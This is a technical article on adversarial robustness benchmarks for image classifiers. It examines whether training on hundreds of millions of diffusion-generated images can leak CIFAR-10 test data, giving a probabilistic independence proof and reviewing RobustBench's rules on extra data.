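# Generated training data and test-set leakage in robustness benchmarks

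## How generated images came to dominate robustness benchmarks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Researchers compare the robustness of image classifiers on public leaderboards. Since 2021 the leading models have trained mainly on generated data, which are images sampled from a generative model (leaderboards call them synthetic images). The most popular benchmark supplies only 50,000 training images, but its top entry used 300 million generated ones.

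Numbers this large raise a concern about test-set leakage, which is any way that information about the particular test images influences the trained model or the choice among models. A model that benefits from leakage does better on the benchmark than it would on new images, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

### How researchers measure robustness

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) gives the standard definition. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes, to an image *x* with correct label *y*. The attack succeeds if the classifier *f*, which outputs one score per class, gives its highest score for *x* + δ to a class other than *y*. The most common choice of Δ is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") ball, which caps the change to each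 pixel value but lets the attacker change every pixel at once. For small images the cap is usually 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. A change this small should leave the correct label the same.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks on the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Many published defences turned out to withstand only the attacks their authors had tried. AutoAttack, which Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, has become the standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions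 of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and then clips the total change back to the limit. Another searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and the last uses the classifier's outputs alone, without gradients.

RobustBench is the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves and list a lower figure when a stronger attack produces one. They exclude classifiers that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or run an optimization loop for each prediction, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. They also mark entries that used extra data.

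Most of the competition takes place on CIFAR-10, a dataset Alex Krizhevsky described in 2009. It has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes it as sparser and more challenging, since each class has only 600 images.

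A normally trained classifier has no robustness at all under these rules. RobustBench lists one that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0% under attack. The remedy that has lasted is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, training solves a nested problem:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of the maximum over permitted δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

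Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and *L* for its loss. For each batch of images, PGD first searches for changes to the images that raise the loss under the current weights. Training then updates the weights to classify the changed images correctly. PGD usually takes ten steps per image, so a training iteration needs about nine times as much compute as a normal one. Madry and colleagues' model reaches 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

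Robust overfitting, a weakness of adversarial training, explains much of what followed. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images, even as accuracy on clean test images continues to improve. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) plotted this for CIFAR-10 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. The decline starts soon after the learning rate drops, two-thirds of the way through training. It disappeared completely when they added 500,000 outside images to the training set, which suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for adversarial training.

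### Generators, FID and pseudo-labels

A generative model learns from a collection of images how to produce new ones of the same kind. Most of the generated data in robustness work comes from diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise of varying strength to real images, and the network learns to recover the clean images. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. An unconditional diffusion model produces images of any class, while a class-conditional one also takes a label, such as "frog" or "truck", and produces an image of that class. The two models that recur in this literature are the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020 and the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) of 2022, which needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. A training-set-only generator is trained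 only on the benchmark's own training split.

The usual score for a generator is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It compares real and generated images by their features in Inception, a network that has already learned to classify photographs. If the features of the real images have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of the generated images have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

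A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID compares whole sets, so it doesn't help detect copies. A generator that only reproduced its training images would have an excellent FID.

Adversarial training also needs a label for every image, but unconditional generators produce images without labels. Researchers therefore use another classifier to predict labels, called pseudo-labels. This classifier need not be robust, because it only labels images that have not been adversarially perturbed. This step is unnecessary with a class-conditional generator, because the requested class serves as the label.

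### From Tiny Images to diffusion models

The first attempts to get past 50,000 images used more photographs. In 2019 several groups independently proposed adding unlabelled outside images to adversarial training. Most later work adopted the data from Carmon and colleagues' *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which used pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures gathered from the web. Their classifier scores 59.53% on RobustBench. A year later, Gowal and others measured the benefit of the additional photographs in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020). The same large network, a 70-layer WideResNet, reached 57.14% without them and 65.87% with them.

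That gap of almost nine points was awkward because progress without outside data had slowed and the outside data had become hard to defend. The creators of Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive pictures. Leakage was also a concern, since Krizhevsky had drawn CIFAR-10, including its test images, from the same collection.

Researchers at DeepMind then asked whether a generator could stand in for the missing photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.58% with images from a DDPM that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training split. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, brought them to 64.20%. In a follow-up paper, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the procedure that most later work has followed:

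1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training split. For CIFAR-10 both see the 50,000 training images only.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generator and let the non-robust classifier assign a pseudo-label to each.
3. Train the robust classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

The third step minimizes the sum of the adversarial loss on real images with their true labels, weighted by α, and the adversarial loss on generated images with their pseudo-labels, weighted by 1 − α. At α = 1 the procedure is plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the robust classifier trains only on generated images. In practice α sets the proportion of real images in each batch.

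With one million DDPM images, the 70-layer network again reached 63.58%. With 100 million images and a longer training run, it reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that had required Tiny Images and 8.96 points above the best earlier result without outside data. Network size mattered less than before. A ResNet-18, which is far smaller, scored 58.50% with the 100 million images, higher than the large network's 57.14% without them.

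It is not obvious why this works, since the generator is trained only on the 50,000 images the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues argue that ordinary augmentations, such as crops and flips, stay too close to the original picture, and that robust training needs additional samples that are varied and do not duplicate the training set. They tested the idea with a deliberately poor generator. For each class they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which came out as coloured blurs. In a mixture with 80% real images, the blurs still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, to 55.37%. Ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is probably real, though small. Copying is unlikely to explain it, since the samples do not look like any photograph in either split. However, the same network gained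 6.29 points from DDPM images, and the experiment with blurs does not explain the rest of that gain.

The method did not need a highly accurate labelling classifier. Gowal and colleagues normally used one that correctly classified 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When they replaced it with one that classified only 74.47% correctly, the 70-layer network still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the previous record without outside data.

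Image quality mattered more, but FID tracks its effect only roughly. StyleGAN2 had the best FID of the four serious generators compared, at 2.57, but a mid-sized classifier reached 58.17% when trained on its images and 60.73% when trained on images from the DDPM, whose FID was 3.15. BigGAN and VDVAE, which had much worse FIDs, gave gains of between one and two points.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the whole pipeline but changed the generator. It replaced the DDPM, whose FID it reported as 3.17, with the newer EDM, which had reached 1.97. People cannot tell the two models' images apart by eye, but the classifiers improved a great deal. With 50 million EDM images, the 70-layer network reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, up from previous bests without outside data of 66.11% and 34.64%. The new scores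 also beat every entry that had used outside photographs. A mid-sized network trained with one million EDM images reached 63.35%, about the same as that architecture had reached with 100 million DDPM images.

Two details of this pipeline matter when auditing similar ones. The first is that for the smaller runs, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored each with a normally trained classifier, and kept the best-scoring fifth of every class. A second model therefore influenced which images entered the training set, even though the labels came from the class-conditional generator. They dropped this selection for runs with more than a million images. The second detail is that each batch in the large runs was 20% real and 80% generated, while an "epoch" still meant 50,000 images. Over 2,000 epochs, the classifier therefore processed about 80 million generated images from a pool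 of 50 million, so it was trained on each one fewer than two times on average, compared with about 400 times for each real image. They also found that the EDM images eliminated robust overfitting, as Tiny Images had.

The record since then has come from more images, better generators and more computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the training approach of Wang and colleagues and fitted a scaling law for robustness. They used three families of generator, with best FIDs of 1.82, 1.76 and 1.65. Their strongest classifier trained on 300 million distinct generated images and reached about 74% robust accuracy, or 73.71% in the leaderboard's evaluation.

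| Year | Model | Images beyond the 50,000 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Tiny Images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | none | 57.14% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | Tiny Images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
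| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

### The leaderboards in 2026

The 2024 model still held first place on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, according to RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, the model by Wang and colleagues led RobustBench with 42.66%, slightly below the original figure because a later attack broke a few more images. In *VanillaBench*, a July survey of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, none of them later than 2024. Bunzel names MeanSparse, a modified version of the 2024 leader, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks it second.

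The ten highest CIFAR-10 entries all depend on generated images, either directly or through a robust classifier that they modify or combine with another. The best entry that lists neither generated images nor extra data ranks 38th, at 58.09%. The gap of more than 15 points also partly reflects the leading models' larger size and longer training. Work outside the leaderboard also suggests that generated images improve robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) treats the 2023 recipe as the state of the art and improves on it by making the classifier's internal features resemble those of the diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, this raised a vision transformer's score from 71.31% to 72.03%. The method typically adds less than one point when generated images are plentiful, whereas going from one million images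 to 20 million, with longer training, added almost four.

One higher figure appeared in November 2026, but it does not belong in the same ranking. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 76.11% on CIFAR-10 without any additional training images. Its classifier adds fresh random noise to the input at every prediction, which RobustBench's rules exclude. Ye, Wang and Zhou also used a version of AutoAttack with two gradient attacks and scored 9,000 of the 10,000 test images, having set the others aside for validation. When they switched the noise off at prediction time, robust accuracy fell to 37.38%, lower than the 46.99% of the ordinary adversarially trained model they started from.

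Among models that meet the rules, those with the best scores were trained on enormous numbers of generated images. The CIFAR-10 record holder used 300 million, or 30,000 for every image in the test set. The test photographs show the same ten kinds of object as the training photographs, at the same tiny resolution, and came from the same web collection. A generator that imitates the training split well should therefore produce pictures that resemble test images, and with enough attempts some will resemble them closely. This raises the questions of whether so many generated images can contain the test set and, if some do match it, whether any information about the test set has leaked.

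## Why a generator trained only on the training set cannot leak an independent test set

Generated images cannot leak a benchmark's test set if the test images are independent of the training images and everything in the pipeline derives from the training images and random numbers. Under these conditions, the generated images carry no information about the particular test images, whether there are one million of them or 300 million. This holds even if some of them look very much like test images. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the practical difficulty is in ensuring that its premises hold, since real pipelines can break them.

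### A formal definition of leakage

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) points out that the literature has no agreed formal definition of data leakage. It informally defines leakage as training a model on information that should not be available during training, which distorts the evaluation. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls the kind relevant here test-to-train leakage, and includes cases where researchers optimize a model to predict one particular test set. This kind of leakage can be defined exactly using probability.

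Let *P* be the distribution of labelled images, that is, the whole process that produced them. For CIFAR-10, that process included searching Tiny Images by keyword and paying students to check the labels. Let *S* be the training set, *T* the test set and *f* the final classifier that a paper reports. The pipeline leaks if *f* and *T* are statistically dependent when *P* is held fixed.

The words "while *P* stays fixed" are necessary because the training set carries information about *P*, and therefore about what the test set is likely to contain. Someone who has never heard of CIFAR-10 can learn from the training set that the test set will contain frogs and trucks. Acquiring this kind of information is the purpose of training. Leakage is information about the test set beyond what *P* provides, namely which particular frogs and trucks ended up in it.

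### The proof

The argument has five premises:

1. *S* and *T* are independent draws from the same fixed distribution *P*.
2. The generator is a function of *S* and random numbers, such as its initial weights and the noise used in training.
3. The generated images are a function of the generator and more random numbers. Any pseudo-labels come from a classifier that is also a function of *S* and random numbers.
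4. The final classifier *f* is a function of *S*, the generated images, their labels and further random numbers. This covers the choice of settings and the choice of which trained model to report.
5. None of the random numbers depend on *S* or *T*.

Substituting each step into the next gives *f* = *h*(*S*, *R*), where *R* stands for all the random numbers and *h* for the entire pipeline. Since *T* is independent of the pair (*S*, *R*), it is independent of anything computed from that pair, including *f*, as claimed.

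Information theory gives a second proof, which also helps to show how much can leak when a premise fails. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Two separate coin tosses have zero mutual information, while a coin toss and a written record of it have one bit. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. The conditional version, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), measures what *Y* adds for someone who already knows *Z*. The chain rule states that what two variables jointly reveal about a third equals what one reveals alone plus what the other adds. Applying it to *T* in both possible orders gives

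*I*(*T*; *S*, *f*) = *I*(*T*; *S*) + *I*(*T*; *f* | *S*)

*I*(*T*; *S*, *f*) = *I*(*T*; *f*) + *I*(*T*; *S* | *f*)

For someone who already knows *S*, the only new thing in *f* is random numbers unrelated to *T*, so *I*(*T*; *f* | *S*) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

*I*(*T*; *f*) = *I*(*T*; *S*) − *I*(*T*; *S* | *f*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*) = 0

The middle inequality is the data processing inequality: no processing of *S*, random or not, can increase its information about anything else. The last step holds because the two splits are independent. The same argument works with the generator or the generated images in place of *f*, however many images are generated.

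Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this proof for a different purpose. They replace *T* with the task a model is supposed to learn, and conclude that a model trained on its own outputs cannot gain information about the task. The training data do hold information about the task, so the bound is not zero, but generated data still cannot raise it. An appendix to *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares sampling from a trained generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but not resolution.

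Generated images clearly make classifiers more robust, which can seem paradoxical. For statistical estimates, the same appendix shows that any benefit must come from the generator acting as a smoothed version of the real data, which makes the estimate less dependent on chance features of the sample. Robust classifiers are more complicated than the estimators in that proof, but the explanation is consistent with generated images eliminating robust overfitting. The 50,000 training images contain more information about *P* than plain adversarial training extracts from them.

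In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) define a classifier's average robustness as the expected distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They prove that average robustness on the generator's distribution and on the real distribution *P* can differ by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two. This is roughly how far the images of each class would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem assumes that both distributions have the same proportion of each class, and it does not involve the test set. A generator that imitates *P* more closely can therefore produce better classifiers, with legitimately higher scores, without any access to test images.

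### What the test score then means

If *f* is independent of *T*, each test image is still a random draw from *P* once *f* is fixed. Let *p* be the probability that *f* correctly classifies a new image from *P* under the benchmark's attack. Each test image is then classified correctly with probability *p*, so test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the whole distribution. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the same justification for ordinary held-out test sets, where independence allows a researcher to put a confidence interval around the score.

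Unbiased does not mean exact, because a test set can happen to be slightly easy or slightly hard. For *n* independent test images the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% robust accuracy on 10,000 images this comes to

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046

or 0.46 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide, about 0.9 points either way. Larger errors quickly become very improbable. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any value of *p*, puts the chance of an error above α at no more than 2exp(−2*n*α²). For an error of three points, roughly the gap between the 2023 and 2024 records on CIFAR-10, this is about one in 33 million. Luck in the draw of test images cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size for a classifier chosen without looking at the test set.

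The interval is too wide for comparing two classifiers on the same test images, since an easy test set raises both scores. Only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If two models disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 images and have similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. Few papers publish the per-image results needed for this calculation.

The interval does not cover two other kinds of error. First, retraining the same network with a new random seed changes its score, as the ten baseline runs by Gowal and colleagues showed. All ten runs used the same test set, so their spread does not include the error from sampling that test set. A researcher comparing training methods, rather than two finished classifiers, has to allow for both run-to-run variation and sampling error. Second, a weak attack produces an overestimate of robust accuracy, which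 a larger test set would not reduce. The value *p* is accuracy under whichever attack the evaluator ran, and whether the test set leaked is a separate question.

### Resembling, copying and depending on the test set

Generated images can bias the robustness estimate only if they depend on the test images. People who worry about generated data often fail to distinguish this from whether the images resemble test images or include copies of them.

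Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher draws 1,000 training points and 100 test points, fits a Gaussian to the training points by computing their mean and variance, and draws a million samples from it. For a test point near zero, the closest sample is typically about a millionth of a unit away. If the researcher rounds everything to three decimal places, the samples will include exact copies of nearly every test point, even though the test points had no influence on the samples. If the researcher replaces the test points with 100 new draws, the same samples will lie just as close to the new points. A classifier trained on the samples would do equally well, on average, on either test set.

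Now suppose the researcher adds the 100 test points and their labels to the million samples. The collection looks almost the same, and the distance from each test point to its nearest sample barely changes. But a classifier that memorizes its training data can reproduce the labels of those 100 points, including any that are mislabelled or atypical, and this advantage disappears on a new test set.

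Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*. They generated 10,000 random points in five dimensions and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. They then used SMOTE, which creates synthetic points between neighbouring members of the rarer class. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifier scored 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied only to the training part after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before the split. Synthetic points filled the same small cube whether SMOTE came before or after the split, so they must often have landed near test points either way. The difference was that when SMOTE came before the split, some synthetic points were created from test points,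 and some ended up in the test set.

The same mistake has inflated published results. Vandewiele and colleagues reimplemented eleven studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a public set of 300 recordings. One study had reported an AUC of 0.994. Its reimplementation reached 0.993 with oversampling before the split and 0.624 with oversampling after it. Across all eleven studies, oversampling after the split gave AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62.

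Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with independence. They took 10,000 images from their DDPM and found each one's nearest neighbour, by Inception features, among training images, test images and the other generated images. The neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%, so the generated images resembled test images no more than they resembled training images. This result can't prove independence, since a few leaked images among 10,000 would hardly change the percentages.

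Unlike in the toy case, a generator of CIFAR-10 images will practically never match a detailed photograph exactly by chance, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. If an auditor finds an exact copy of a test image in a generated set, that is evidence of dependence, and one of the premises is probably false. Finding no copies doesn't establish independence, because a researcher who picks the best of twenty classifiers by test score makes the chosen classifier depend on the test set without changing any generated image.

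### Where the premises fail

The independence of the splits is a premise about the benchmark, not the generator. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) defines datasets as independent if the data in one cannot be predicted from the other, and gives neighbouring frames of a video as an example of data that are not independent. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* gives the example of twins, one in the training set and one in the test set, who act like noisy duplicates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, include duplicates and related samples in a taxonomy of eight types of leakage, which they based on errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. In image benchmarks, the main risk is photographs that occur in both splits. A generator that memorizes such a photograph can reproduce a test image even if its developers used only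 the training split. In the proof, *I*(*T*; *S*) is then no longer zero, and the data processing inequality guarantees only that the generator adds nothing to the leakage already present in *S*.

Components trained on other data break the chain at a different point. If the pipeline also uses some outside component *E*, such as a pretrained generator or a labelling classifier trained on web images, then *f* is a function of *S*, *E* and random numbers. Li and colleagues extend their bound to outside signals of this kind, and with the test set in place of their task it becomes

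*I*(*T*; *f*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*) + *I*(*T*; *E* | *S*)

If the training and test sets are independent, the component can leak at most what it reveals about the test images beyond what the training set reveals. This is zero for a network trained on unrelated pictures and may be large for one trained on the test images. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a current example of the second case from language models. Asked to solve one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, the pretrained model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered and then wrote out the following test problems in order.

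Choices made by test score break the premise that *R* is unrelated to *T*, because the settings of the pipeline then depend on earlier test results. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a bound that shows how much this could matter. They wrote it for training data, but it applies equally to a test set that has influenced the model. For right-or-wrong scoring it is

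|expected bias| ≤ √(*I*(*T*; *f*) / 2*n*)

with information measured in natural units, of which one equals about 1.44 bits. Zero information means zero bias, as before. Picking the best of *k* classifiers that were fixed in advance conveys at most ln *k*, so for 100 classifiers and 10,000 images the bias is at most 1.5 points. The bound gives little reassurance once actual images get through. It permits a bias of five points from only 50 units of information, or about nine bytes, and a single uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes.

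If a premise fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't establish how much, if at all, a score is inflated. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Sharma compared leaky and clean pipelines on eight tabular datasets. Adding copies of 20% of the test rows, with labels, to the training data raised AUC by an average of 1.52 points. The increase was 2.55 points for random forests, which can isolate individual data points, and 0.65 for logistic regression. Standardizing features with means and variances from the whole dataset also breaks the separation between training and test data, but it changed AUC by only −0.01 points. These were small classical models, so the figures don't transfer to adversarially trained networks, but the effect of leakage there probably also depends on the model's capacity to memorize.

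Readers often can't tell whether the premises hold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 papers proposing oversampling methods. Of these, 34 state that they resampled only the training data, and 36 don't say. The remaining paper's reported numbers of synthetic samples imply that it oversampled the whole dataset before splitting it.

### The estimate holds for one distribution

Even when every premise holds, the test score estimates accuracy only on *P*, and accuracy can be lower even on data collected in nearly the same way. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images from Tiny Images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers, tested without any attack, scored between 3 and 15 points lower on it than on the original test set. A widely used WideResNet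 dropped from 95.9% to 89.7%.

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between old and new scores into three parts: the bias from adapting models to the old test set, the change from *P* to a slightly different distribution *P*′, and sampling error on the new set. Independence removes the adaptation bias, apart from ordinary sampling error, but not the change of distribution, to which they attribute most of the drop. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

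Generated data could make this limit more important. A generator fitted to CIFAR-10's training split imitates *P*, including its mix of search keywords, its cars from the 2000s and the labellers' idea of a clear picture. A classifier trained on 300 million such images might gain robustness that holds for new draws from *P* but is smaller for photographs from another source. Kapoor and Narayanan would count this as leakage if a paper made claims about photographs in general, because the test set would not come from the distribution the claims are about. It isn't leakage under the definition used here, since *f* can be independent of *T*. Only a test on photographs from another source would reveal the smaller gain.

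## Deciding whether data counts as external

The independence proof allows a pipeline only two inputs, the training set *S* and random numbers *R*. External data is a third input, *E*, consisting of information from outside the benchmark's training split that enters the pipeline as images, labels or pretrained weights. Published ideas, such as network designs and learning-rate schedules, do not count as external data. They owe a good deal to experiments on other datasets, but everyone can use them, and if they counted, no paper would be free of external data.

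Papers and leaderboards don't always agree on which data counts as external. Three rules are possible, and a model can satisfy one while breaking another. The appropriate rule depends on what the reader wants to compare.

### An image rule, an information rule and a budget rule

The loosest rule is an image rule, which bars the final classifier from training on photographs from any other dataset. It is easy to check because papers normally name their datasets. It also worked well around 2020, when outside data usually meant Tiny Images, because researchers without such a collection could compare their methods with one another rather than with groups that had half a million more photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that even unlabeled external datasets are not always available.

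Generators created a loophole in this rule. A researcher could train a generator on Tiny Images, then train the classifier only on generated images. The classifier's training set would contain no outside photographs, but the classifier would still benefit from what the generator had learned from millions of them.

An information rule closes the gap by excluding external data from every component, including the generator, the labelling classifier, any filter and the initial weights. It makes comparisons fair when the question is how much robustness each method can extract from the same 50,000 labelled images, which is what Gowal and colleagues set out to answer. The rule also fits the independence proof, since a pipeline without *E* has no outside component that might carry information about the test set.

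The rule has two drawbacks. Checking compliance requires tracing the history of every component. The results are also less relevant to practice, because a team that needs a robust classifier for a product has little reason to refuse weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories.

A budget rule also counts resources, such as compute or the number of images the classifier processes, which helps separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Wang and colleagues apply a limited version. They fix each epoch at 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated pool, so adding generated images doesn't make an epoch longer. But in their main comparison, the 70-layer network that reached 70.69% trained for 2,000 epochs, while the 57.14% baseline without generated images trained for 200, so the newer model processed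 ten times as many images.

The smaller experiments are a fairer test, and generated images still help a great deal in them. A 28-layer network trained for 400 epochs reached 54.57% robust accuracy without generated images and 63.69% with a pool of 20 million. Without generated images, accuracy was slightly lower after 800 epochs, at 53.13%, and more compute would not have helped because robust overfitting sets in early. With them, accuracy rose to 65.66% after 800 epochs and 67.31% after 2,400, a gain of 3.6 points over the 400-epoch result.

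Pool size, which leaderboards report, matters less than it seems to. In a separate set of 400-epoch runs, one million generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.37% to 63.35%, and increasing the pool to 50 million added only 1.18 points. A 400-epoch run processes at most 16 million generated images, so most of the 50 million go unused.

It is hard to say what a complete compute budget should include. Drawing 50 million images at 20 steps each takes a billion denoising steps, and training the generator also takes compute. A budget rule also doesn't restrict where information comes from, so a classifier could stay within a strict compute limit and still depend on a generator trained on the test set. A budget rule therefore seems more useful as a supplement to the information rule than as a replacement.

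### RobustBench's extra-data column

Croce and colleagues write that their leaderboard highlights extra data because it "gives a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. In 2021, the leaderboard already treated generated images differently from outside photographs. Of that year's top three CIFAR-10 entries, which their paper reproduces, two used outside photographs and have a tick in the extra-data column. The other used one million generated images, and has a cross and a note giving the number of images.

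The leaderboard has largely kept to this convention. On its CIFAR-10 page, RobustBench notes that 22 entries used additional synthetic images in training, and it marks all 22 as using no extra data. The number of synthetic images given in the notes ranges from one million to 300 million. The CIFAR-100 page has ten such entries, all marked the same way.

The stated reason for highlighting extra data is that it gives a clear advantage, but generated images give one too, so this reason does not justify treating them differently. The best justification is that a generator trained only on the training set adds no outside information. On that reading, the column records whether a model used outside information. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* is consistent with this, since its classifier starts from ImageNet pretraining and it appears to have a tick on both CIFAR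 pages.

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 entry adds it to the 70-layer model by Wang and colleagues. RobustBench marks the original model as using no extra data but appears to mark the MeanSparse version as using some, although the entry's note lists no further data that would explain the change. The two MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR-10 page, in second and seventh place, appear to have the same discrepancy with the models they modify. Removing every entry marked as using extra data would exclude all three MeanSparse models but keep the networks they were made from.

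The likely cause is how submitters supply the information. According to the software's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, an evaluation script writes a small file with the model's accuracy, and the submitter fills in the remaining fields by hand. One of these, "additional_data", takes true or false and has no definition. For the same network, a submitter who counts 50 million generated images as additional data could reasonably enter "true", while one who counts only photographs would enter "false".

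Even if everyone interpreted the field the same way, a true-or-false value could not record what a generator was trained on. A note that a model used one million synthetic images would be the same whether the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The field is a reasonable first filter, but determining whether a model satisfies the information rule requires checking its paper and code.

### Hard cases

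The table applies the three rules to components that might appear in a CIFAR-10 pipeline. The image rule is taken literally, as a ban on outside photographs in the classifier's own training set. The last column shows separately whether each component could leak the test set.

| Component | Image rule | Information rule | What a budget should count | Could it leak the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
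| Public diffusion checkpoint trained on the CIFAR-10 training split | Allowed | Allowed | Training the generator, sampling, and images processed | Not if the splits are independent and nobody chose the checkpoint by test results |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | Allowed | External | The above, plus 1.2 million outside photographs | Yes, because ImageNet contains some CIFAR-10 test images |
| Text-to-image model trained on web pictures | Allowed | External | The above, plus the web pictures and their captions | Possibly; it depends on whether the web pictures include test images |
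| Outside classifier used to label or filter images | Allowed | External | Training the classifier, including its data | Yes, if it trained on test images |
| ImageNet-trained network used only to compute FID | Allowed | Allowed if the score is only reported; borderline if it decides which generator to use | Very little | Only if the score compares generated images with test images and affects a choice |

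Whether a public checkpoint counts as external depends on which images it was trained on, not on who trained it. Gowal and colleagues downloaded three of their four serious CIFAR-10 generators and trained only BigGAN themselves, and Wang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 checkpoint released by EDM's developers. If a downloaded checkpoint was trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it is no more external than a generator trained in-house, but its user has to take the developers' word for that or find a way to check.

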